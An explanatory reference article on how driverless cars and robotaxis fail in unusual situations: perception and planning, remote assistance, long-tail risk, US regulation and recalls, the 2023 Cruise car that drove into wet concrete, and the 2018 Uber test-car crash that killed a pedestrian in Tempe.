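# How self-driving cars fail in unusual situations: cases from wet concrete to closed freeways

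## How a driverless car decides where to go, and where that can fail

A driverless car travels on public roads with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. Under the usual definition, from the engineering body SAE International's standard J3016, an ADS is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis (quoted in American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2018). Driver-assistance features in private cars do not meet this definition, because a person must still watch the road and be ready to take over. A robotaxi is a car with an ADS that carries passengers for hire.

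Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) put the fleet at 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. Robotaxis handle ordinary traffic well enough to run as a commercial service, but they have also driven into floodwater, entered closed construction zones and stalled in a blackout. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, which has the most cars on the road and has filed detailed recall reports, so the number of cases alone does not show that its cars are worse than other companies' cars.

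### One decision, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a two-way city street and a delivery van is double-parked in its lane. Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) describes double-parked vehicles, whose riders can hop out at any second, as part of a normal journey in San Francisco.

The ADS first has to work out where the car is. Waymo maps an area in detail before starting service there, including lane markers, curbs, stop signs and crosswalks, and the software matches live sensor readings against that map. The van is not on the map, so the car has to detect it with its three types of sensor. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that bounces off a van 30 metres ahead is back in about 200 billionths of a second, and millions of pulses build up a three-dimensional outline. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, such as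 the colour of hazard lights or the words on a temporary sign. Radar measures distance and speed, even in rain and fog.

The software next has to identify objects from these readings and work out which surface the car can drive on. It checks one sensor's readings against another's. In Waymo's San Francisco examples, lidar helps establish whether a stop sign in the camera image is only a reflection in a shop window, and radar helps show that steam from a utility hole is not an obstacle. Surfaces can be harder to recognize than objects, because an undrivable surface may be as flat as a drivable one. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, which was then General Motors' driverless-car company, drove into wet concrete in San Francisco.

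A robotaxi can recognise a van more easily than it can tell whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic. A van queuing at a red light has the same shape and stands in the same place as a double-parked one. Hazard lights, an open rear door and an empty road ahead suggest a delivery, while brake lights and a row of stationary cars suggest a queue. If the software mistakes a queue for a parked van, the robotaxi may pull out into the oncoming lane and have no gap to merge back into. If it mistakes a parked van for part of a queue, it could wait behind the empty van for ten minutes.

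Then the ADS predicts what other road users will do. It computes several possible paths for each, because the van may pull away, an oncoming car may slow down, and a courier may step into the road. Waymo's software has learned, for instance, that pedestrians are likely to be near vehicles with open doors.

To choose a path, the car compares its options: wait, edge forward for a better view, or use the oncoming lane to pass the van. Each option involves some risk, delay or legal problem, and passing means crossing the centre line. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a backstop when a path fails the check. The car then follows the chosen path by steering, accelerating and braking. New sensor readings keep arriving during the manoeuvre,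 so when a courier steps out halfway through, the predictions change and, if all goes well, so does the path.

Not every developer builds these steps as separate pieces of software. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at its scale, though it has an obvious commercial interest in that judgement. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design, with a fast component that fuses the sensor data and a slower one, trained on images and language, that helps interpret the scene. In its example, a vehicle is on fire, and a sensible driver would turn round even though the lane beside it may be physically clear. The steps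 are therefore best read as a list of what the system has to get right, however its software is organised.

### Where the car may drive, and what happens when it cannot go on

A developer allows its ADS to drive only within an operational design domain (ODD), which is a set of roads, weather, speeds and times. One company might permit city streets by day and night but no freeways, while another might exclude snow.

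An ODD keeps a car away from conditions the developer has anticipated. It helps much less when something unusual happens on a permitted street. Conditions can also change during a trip, so a car that set off well inside its ODD can be outside it an hour later without having crossed any boundary on a map. A person or system then has to detect the change.

Developers provide remote assistance for situations in which the ADS has no clear way forward. The ADS sends a question, a remote assistant answers it, and the ADS goes on driving. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. To confirm which lane the cones close, the assistant can watch video from the car's exterior cameras live, rewind it, and look at a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. An assistant can also request that the car use a particular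 lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. For the double-parked van, the question might be whether it is going to move.

SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person operates the vehicle. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that an update of J3016 gave the two functions separate terms. The companies rely heavily on this distinction. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven of them to ask how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice. Waymo made the same point and added that the ADS can reject a suggestion. It also wrote that an answer takes seconds on average and that the ADS resolves most requests before one arrives. Seconds are too long when someone steps out from behind a van, so the software in the car still has to avoid collisions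 on its own.

The line between advising a car and driving it is less clear than the companies suggest. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though it said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that Waymo's assistants are remote drivers "in a very real sense", even if they do not fully operate the cars.

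All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff step in, so it is hard to judge how much the cars depend on this help. Waymo did disclose that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time. That is about one for every 43 cars in a fleet of 3,000, which can work only while few cars need help at once. An ADS can overrule an assistant who proposes a path through a cyclist it has detected, but if it requested help because its own evidence was unclear, it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office points to a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

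If no help comes, or the help does not resolve the problem, the ADS should bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, for when it cannot safely continue the trip. In its reply to Senator Markey, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox gives an automated pullover as an example. Aurora's trucks would pull off the freeway if an assistant failed to respond, and Waymo's cars look for a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact. Markey's office objects that these plans assume the vehicle can reach such a place without guidance. Stopping may also still carry risk, since a stop that is safe for the passenger may block an ambulance, and a stop in a fast lane may not be safe for anyone.

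### Edge cases and the long tail

An edge case is a situation rare or odd enough that the developer's design, data or tests may not have covered it. A double-parked van with a ladder sliding off its roof, while a police officer waves traffic onto the pavement, is probably an edge case, though a double-parked van alone is not.

Any single edge case may be so unlikely that most human drivers never meet it. A fleet is different. Liberal.gr, in *Waymo*, reported in 2026 that the company was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities. Take an event that occurs on average once in a million trips:

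500,000 trips a week × 1/1,000,000 = 0.5 events a week, or about 26 a year.

If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in a given week is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent, and the chance over four weeks is about 86 per cent. Someone who makes 1,000 car trips a year would wait 1,000 years, on average, for one such event.

The long tail is the very large number of different situations that are each rare but together occur often across a big fleet. If a hundred different situations each turn up once in a million trips, this fleet meets one of them about 50 times a week, or seven times a day. That is consistent with Waymo's remark that it handles "one in a million events" on a weekly basis. Real events cluster more than this calculation assumes, since a storm or a power cut can put dozens of cars into the same rare situation in one evening. Nobody knows most of the true rates,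 because measuring them takes an enormous number of miles.

Machine learning struggles with rare situations, known as the long tail, because it has little data on them. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) treats road works as a long-tail situation that driving datasets under-represent. The study turned dashcam videos into simulations and tested path-planning programs on 2,201 scenes from 17 US cities. The simulator supplied the positions of surrounding objects, so the programs did not have to detect anything, but they still did badly. The purely learned planners scored between about 18 and 33 out of 100 when the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements, and the best program, which added a rule-based safety mechanism to a learned planner, scored 57.5. A common fault was failing to make the lane changes that the temporary layout required. The experiment shows that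 a car can choose the wrong path even with nearly perfect information about the street, but the scores do not carry over to any commercial robotaxi, because these were research programs trained on ordinary driving.

### Four kinds of failure

The four failure labels in the table are this reference's own, not an official or industry scheme.

| Kind of failure | Meaning | With the double-parked van |
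|---|---|---|
| Detection failure | The car does not sense or recognise the relevant object, surface or sign. | The software misses the open door that sticks out into the road. |
| Interpretation failure | The car senses something but misjudges what it is, what it will do or what has just happened. | The software treats the parked van as part of a queue. |
| Priority failure | The car recognises the hazard or rule but lets another goal outweigh it. | The car squeezes past a courier it has detected, to keep the trip moving. |
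| Recovery failure | What the car or its human helpers do after the first problem causes further harm or obstruction. | The car clips the door, then pulls away with somebody caught against it. |

One incident can involve several of these failures. A car may misread a scene, stop, receive a wrong answer from an assistant and then make things worse by acting on it. How a failure is classified also depends on the evidence available. A bystander can't tell whether a car failed to detect a barrier or detected it and drove on anyway, because only the developer's logs record the difference.

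### Who oversees these cars in the United States

The two most important federal bodies are the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). NHTSA sets vehicle safety standards and can require manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects. NTSB investigates selected crashes and incidents, states their probable cause, and can recommend changes but not order them. In April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed investigations and two open ones. Both open investigations were about Waymo cars.

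States decide who may operate on their roads, and California divides this work between two agencies. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment. The DMV first permitted driverless cars on 2 April 2018 and made its largest revision to the rules since then on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, the revised rules have allowed a police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, as the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service and collects data on it. Hubbard (2026)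 uses those data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026.

### Why a "recalled" robotaxi may still be on the road

NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls* describes a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. In guidance on automated safety technology, NHTSA considered vulnerabilities in such technology to be defects if they pose that kind of risk. Cars in a robotaxi fleet tend to run the same software, so the group is often the whole fleet, and one car's mistake can lead to a recall of thousands.

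Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. If one refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in federal court, where the agency has to prove its case. Once a manufacturer determines that a defect exists, it files a report with NHTSA, notifies owners and provides a free remedy.

In a software recall, the manufacturer fixes the car by changing its software, often over a wireless connection. The manufacturer has the same legal duties as in any other recall. Bloomberg Law's *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* notes that it must mail letters to owners even if their cars already have the update. A developer that owns its robotaxis can update the whole fleet without waiting for anyone to visit a garage, sometimes before the recall becomes public.

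A recalled driverless car may still be carrying passengers, and it need not have gone back to a factory. It may already have the new software, or it may be running under an interim remedy, a temporary restriction such as keeping off certain roads, while engineers work on the defect. According to NHTSA's *2024 Annual Recalls Report*, nearly 80 per cent of all vehicle recalls from 2020 to 2024 had a final remedy within 60 days. If the final remedy is not ready by then, the manufacturer must send owners an interim notice. NHTSA monitors the results, and if a remedy looks inadequate, the agency can open a new investigation into the recall and have the remedy changed.

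## The Cruise car that drove into wet concrete

On Tuesday 15 August 2023, a driverless Cruise car drove into fresh concrete at a paving site on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco. Mihalascu (2023), in *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*, places the site between Fillmore and Steiner Streets. The car went only a short distance before its front wheels sank and it got stuck. It had no passengers, and there were no reports of injuries.

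Rachel Gordon, a spokesperson for San Francisco's Department of Public Works, told the New York Times that cones marked off the site and workers with flags stood at each end of the block, according to Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023). Cruise confirmed on social media that one of its vehicles "drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete", and said it had recovered the vehicle and was in touch with the city. Digital Trends' *An autonomous car in San Francisco got stuck in wet concrete* reported that Cruise workers had hauled the car out before the concrete could dry. That part of the road needed repaving, and Gordon said that Cruise would pay.

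Much of the press coverage relies on two people. Gordon described the cones and flags. Her city was trying to limit Cruise's expansion that same week, but Cruise's statement did not dispute her account. Paul Harvey, a resident who photographed the car, told the news site SFGATE that it "can't tell that it's freshly poured concrete", and Business Insider put a version of this in its headline. But Harvey was describing a car that was already stuck, so his remark is a guess about the cause.

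The public record contains no technical explanation of the incident. Autoblog noted at the time that Cruise had offered none, and Digital Trends asked the company how the car had ended up in the concrete but published no answer. No known recall or software change is linked to the incident. The lack of an explanation may be partly because no rule required Cruise to give one. Five days before the incident, state commissioner Genevieve Shiroma had pointed out that no federal or state regulation required robotaxi companies to report "street interference incidents", in which their cars get in the way of emergency crews, road workers or other traffic. Her remark appears in *San Francisco’s Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization* (2023), in which the city asked the state to put Cruise's expansion on hold.

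### Where the failure could lie

Harvey's guess may be correct but incomplete. Fresh concrete that is level with the finished road may not stand out in lidar data. A camera could pick up a difference in colour or sheen, but the software would need to have been trained to interpret it, and few cars ever encounter wet concrete. Still, the surface can only explain the last few metres. The car was already inside a site that it should not have entered, and a human driver who stops at the cones does not need to recognise wet concrete either.

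The software may have detected the cones without identifying the road as closed. A Chevrolet Bolt, the model Cruise used, is about 1.8 metres wide without its mirrors, so it would fit between cones set three metres apart. If the software treats each cone as a separate object to avoid, the gap is a usable path. To recognize the closure, it has to group the cones into a line and determine which side is open to traffic. The *Dash2Sim* results suggest that temporary layouts are hard to follow even when detection is not the problem.

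A second possibility is that the car's ADS did not interpret the flaggers' signals. An ADS can recognise a person with a flag as a pedestrian, and avoid hitting them, without treating the flag as an instruction. The City of San Francisco's motion gives some support to this idea. It describes two earlier cases in which a driverless Cruise car entered a work zone, on 17 May 2023 near 22nd Avenue and Ocean Avenue and on 5 June near Bacon Street and Cambridge Street. Both times the car stopped only when a flagger stepped in front of it to block its path. Software that yields to people in the road but does not respond to signals from the roadside would behave this way.

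In its motion, the city also cites a junction where a fire had knocked out the traffic lights. Police and parking control officers were directing traffic by hand, and a Cruise car reportedly blocked the junction for about 30 minutes. This is also consistent with trouble following human directions, though the dead lights could have caused the problem instead. The city chose these examples to support its case against Cruise, and it did not describe what the flaggers in May and June had signalled before they stepped out.

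The type of closure also matters. Flaggers at both ends of a block often mean that traffic is taking turns in one remaining lane. If so on Golden Gate Avenue, the car may have been allowed to enter the block but then mistakenly taken the coned-off side. If the whole block was closed, it should never have entered. City records might show which it was without any help from Cruise, because SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, reviews contractors' traffic control plans, issues special traffic permits and enforces safety rules in work zones.

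An outdated map is a weaker explanation. A map that showed the street as open would explain why the car chose that route, but a robotaxi has to handle changes that are not on its map, and the cones were visible. Routing may still have contributed. After the May car left the work zone, it circled the block and returned to the site twice more. The system apparently did not rule out that street after the first encounter, even for a few minutes.

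Cruise's logs could show which of these explanations is right. The table uses the four failure labels from the previous section and adds two possibilities: the car recognised the closure and drove in anyway, or a remote assistant sent it there.

| Possible cause | What the logs would contain | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The car missed the cones | No cones among the detected objects | Detection |
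| The car saw the cones but did not read them as a closure | Cones listed one by one, with a planned path between them | Interpretation |
| The car did not understand a flagger | A pedestrian at the roadside, with no instruction attached | Interpretation |
| The car recognised the closure and went in anyway | A closure on record, with a path through it rated above stopping | Priority |
| The map was out of date | A street marked as open after paving had begun | A contributing cause |
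| The car took wet concrete for road | A surface marked as drivable until the wheels sank | Detection or interpretation |
| A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | A request for help and a reply that led into the site | Recovery |

More than one explanation in the table could be right. The two earlier entries make an isolated sensor fault somewhat less likely, because they suggest that Cruise cars had a recurring problem with work zones. The evidence is thin, because there are only two cases, nobody has published how many work zones the fleet passed through without trouble, and the software may have changed between June and August.

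### Cruise's internal findings on holes

In November 2023, The Intercept reported that, according to internal Cruise documents, the company knew its robotaxis struggled to detect large holes in the road (Blue Mountain Eagle, *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*). SFist's *Cruise Recalling Self-Driving Robotaxis Nationwide Amidst Report Vehicles Had Safety Issues* (2023) says The Intercept also reported that Cruise cars had almost driven into a hole full of construction workers and that the company had kept its cars on the road. The documents also covered the cars' difficulty recognising children. Cruise spokesperson Erik Moser told TheStreet that the report was "misrepresenting" the company's practices and operations.

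Other developers also find holes difficult. Kodiak, which makes driverless trucks, calls them "negative obstacles". In *How Kodiak Teaches Autonomous Vehicles to Read the Road*, Baddam contrasts large objects, which are straightforward to detect and avoid, with potholes, puddles and ditches, which lie at or below ground level.

Simple geometry shows why. A sensor on the roof looks down at the road at a shallow angle, so the near edge of a hole hides most of what is inside. Let the sensor be at height *h*, the near edge at distance *d*, and the hole *w* metres long in the direction of travel. The sensor can then see the far wall only down to a depth of

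*h* × *w* / *d*.

From 30 metres away, a sensor two metres above the road can see only the top 2 × 3 / 30 = 0.2 metres of the far wall of a pit three metres long. From 10 metres, it can see the top 0.6 metres. A worker in the pit can be even harder to see. If they stand in the middle with the top of their head 1.25 metres below the road, the sensor has no line of sight to them until it is 2.4 metres from the edge, and by then the front bumper is close to the edge too. The car therefore has to rely on subtler evidence, such as missing lidar returns where the road should be, or on the barriers around the hole.

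Wet concrete has no such edge or wall, so the findings about holes cannot explain what happened on Golden Gate Avenue. They do suggest that if a car's sensors can't be trusted to recognise a dangerous surface, the car needs to recognise the cones and barriers around it. On The Intercept's account, Cruise had reason to know about that weakness, but SFist's and Blue Mountain Eagle's accounts of the documents do not establish whether it knew before August 2023.

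### The robotaxi that fell into a pit in Chongqing

In August 2025, a robotaxi carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in the Chinese city of Chongqing. The car belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* reports that the pit was three metres deep and in the city's Yongchuan district. Bystanders lowered a ladder, and the passenger climbed out unharmed. The Standard and Gulf News' *Autonomous Baidu taxi plunges into construction pit, sparks safety debate in China* date the fall to 6 August, while a post by Shanghai Daily gives 7 August.

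There is good evidence that the Baidu robotaxi fell into the construction pit. Reuters verified the location of videos shared online, according to its report in TimesLIVE, *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China* (2025), but had no information on how the car got there. A shop owner told a Chinese newspaper that the site had barriers and warning signs, but it was unclear whether the car hit a barrier on its way in. These reports also do not rule out a gap in the barriers, which would put some of the blame on whoever set them up.

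Baidu did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Standard quotes the company as saying that safety was its "top priority" and that its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without a "liability accident", presumably one for which it was at fault. This figure is not much help here because it doesn't show how many dug-up roads the cars had encountered, and an accident can reveal a weakness in the ADS whoever is legally liable.

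The car in Chongqing faced a missing section of road, and the Cruise car in San Francisco faced a surface too soft to drive on. These are different sensing problems, but both cars apparently got past measures that would have stopped most human drivers. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026) reports a similar case involving a third company, Waymo, whose car drove through cones into a freeway work zone in May 2026, according to a passenger.

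### The state vote, the fire truck and the fleet cut

The incident made news partly because of its timing. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day. Many reports of the incident mentioned the vote, but it probably wasn't the reason the car was on Golden Gate Avenue. Cruise could previously charge for driverless rides only in limited areas and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (CPUC, 2023), but free driverless rides were already legal throughout the city at any hour. The car had no passengers, and Cruise could have had it on that street before the vote.

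The vote mattered mostly because it set no limit on the size of Cruise's fleet. According to the City of San Francisco's motion, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had said in July that the company would expand its fleet of 390 cars several times over within six months. City officials expected the number of incidents to grow at least in proportion. The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise blamed a music festival for overloading the wireless network.

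The city filed its motion on 16 August, the day after the car got stuck. It cited more than 600 reports by the public and city employees that driverless cars had interfered with street operations, and nearly 60 written reports from the fire department since April 2022. Those totals cover all driverless cars, not just Cruise's. The city thought they were too low because nobody was required to report such incidents.

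On 17 August, shortly after 10 p.m., a Cruise car and a fire truck collided in the Tenderloin neighbourhood. Hull (2023), in *Cruise robotaxi hits San Francisco firetruck*, reports Cruise's account that the car entered the junction on a green light and the truck, apparently on its way to an emergency, struck it. An ambulance took away the car's only passenger, whose injuries Cruise believed were not severe. A Cruise manager later said that the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light, which made its path harder for the car to predict. If so, the problem differed from the one on Golden Gate Avenue. A city robotaxi must also be able to handle it, because emergency vehicles are allowed to break ordinary traffic rules.

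Cruise then agreed with state officials to cut its San Francisco fleet by half immediately. California Globe (2023) reported about 300 cars in use at night and 100 during the day that month, so half would be roughly 150 and 50. Hetzner (2023), in *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*, describes the cut as a precaution during the investigation that followed the fire-truck crash. The stuck car may have added to the pressure on Cruise, but there is no evidence that it would have led to the cut by itself. Scientific American's *'Robo-Taxi Takeover' Hits Speed Bumps* reported that the investigation was still unresolved in October, when California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing permits after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian.

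## The Uber test car that could not classify a pedestrian with a bicycle

On the night of Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes hers as the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. Investigators published the Uber software's record almost second by second, whereas Cruise's logs from the later and far less serious failure on Golden Gate Avenue have not become public.

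The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. It was not part of a robotaxi service. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The software is long out of use, so the crash doesn't indicate how often current robotaxis make such mistakes, but few other cases show as clearly how they develop.

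According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes, the road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand side of the road, about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the median also had decorative brick paving that looked like a path.

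### The last six seconds

The table follows the ADS data in NTSB's report. "Other" was the software's class for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | No path predicted; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
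| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the left lane, beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the ADS plans to steer round to the right |
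| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's lane; steering round is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the SUV's lane; the delay ends, an alert sounds and the ADS plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the steering wheel, which switches off the ADS |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | Vasquez brakes |

The SUV was already slowing 1.5 seconds before impact, but only for a right turn on its planned route. The data do not show whether the gradual slowdown that the ADS planned 0.2 seconds before impact had begun when Vasquez took the wheel. Nobody braked hard until after the SUV hit Herzberg.

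The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, but the software failed to interpret what the radar had detected. A Cruise car had a similar failure in 2023, when it misread a collision with a pedestrian.

### Why the predicted path kept changing

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and its tracking history, the series of places where the sensors had already located it. The goal depended on how the software classified the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of following that lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the software stopped using the tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification.

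Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 3 metres from the median kerb. Based on the lane widths, the middle of the SUV's lane was about 12 metres from the kerb, so she walked roughly 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. By 4.2 seconds before impact, lidar had tracked her for a full second, during which she would have moved about 1.6 metres closer to the SUV's lane. A straight line through those positions would have put her inside the lane about three seconds later, with the SUV just over a second away. But 4.2 seconds before impact, the software reclassified her from "other" to vehicle and dropped her earlier positions. It could not calculate her speed or direction from a single position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was.

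Even when her classification held for a few tenths of a second, giving the software a little history to work with, it assigned her the goal of a car or cyclist and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path.

The NTSB does not explain why the classification was so unstable. A person walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side, has a different outline from a pedestrian or a cyclist, which may have contributed. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports a milder form of the same problem in roadside lidar units. They classified 47 of 48 road users correctly over most of each track, but the classifier could move through several classes while its estimate of an object's size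 was still growing. The paper suggests giving the classifier more memory so that it favours the most probable class over the whole track.

Losing the history can also make a car too hesitant. In tests described in *ADPerf* (2025), driving software dropped sensor frames, and its tracker treated some obstacles as gone. When an obstacle returned, the software had no location history for it and predicted its path badly. The car then replanned so often that it froze.

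### Pedestrians away from a crosswalk

Even if Uber's software had classified Herzberg correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. The software did not assign pedestrians outside crosswalks a goal, such as crossing the road. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

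The NTSB does not give Uber's reason for leaving jaywalkers out of the software's design, but the company knew that people crossed there and elsewhere between junctions. It relied on its safety drivers to cover this known gap and trained them with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers. Vasquez and other drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Pedestrians crossing between junctions are an ordinary part of city traffic, though a woman pushing a bicycle across a stretch of road that looked unlit may be unusual.

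### The one-second delay before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the ADS delayed its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. The ADS did not alert her when the second began.

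If the danger remained, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

The logged speeds put the SUV about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. It was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Stopping in that distance requires a steady deceleration of

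19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s².

That was more than Uber allowed but slightly less than the SUV could manage on that road, which police measured at about 9 m/s². Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the SUV would probably still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed.

Removing the delay alone would have achieved less. With the increase in braking limited to 5 m/s³, the SUV needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same maximum braking, it would have hit her at roughly a little over 20 mph.

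KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* gives a simpler account, repeating NTSB's preliminary finding that emergency braking did not operate under computer control. NTSB's final report shows that the ADS could brake hard in an emergency, but only after the delay and only if doing so could prevent the collision.

### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that Volvo's features and the ADS were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

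Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support when it recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, which the standard XC90 either avoided or hit only after slowing considerably.

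In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later, but then waited a second instead of braking immediately. The Volvo system's advantage therefore came partly from earlier recognition and partly from braking without that delay.

### Needless stops and late ones

Uber told NTSB that it added the delay because of false alarms. An experimental ADS can detect a hazard that does not exist, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may injure its occupants or be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the ADS was driving. NTSB does not report how many of these collisions, if any, followed needless braking.

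Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles and the car meets a real emergency every 100,000 miles. If it brakes at once for every alarm, it makes 100 needless emergency stops for each useful one. A one-second check that clears 95 of the 100 false alarms leaves five needless stops. But in the real emergency, the check means that a car travelling at 43 mph covers another 19 metres before it starts to brake.

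Developers also find it hard to count false alarms, because braking changes what happens next. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) counts a collision prediction as true if the collision would have happened without the braking. It checks this by reconstructing the car's movement without the braking and comparing it with the other road user's recorded path. The method assumes that neither the car nor the other road user would have reacted much to the other in those few seconds.

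A car can also slow down gently while its software is still uncertain. If the SUV had braked at a fairly mild 2 m/s² from 3.9 seconds before impact, it would have reached the point of impact about a second later, at around 23 mph. Herzberg would have walked another 1.6 metres by then and might have been clear of it. But the car would also slow down for many objects that never enter its path, which passengers and following drivers may not tolerate. This trade-off did not arise with Herzberg, because until 1.5 seconds before impact Uber's software wrongly predicted, with no sign of uncertainty, that she would stay out of the way.

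### The safety driver and the probable cause

Vasquez was Uber's fallback, but she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before impact and did not look back at the road until about one second before it. She had been looking down there for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. NHPR reports that her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

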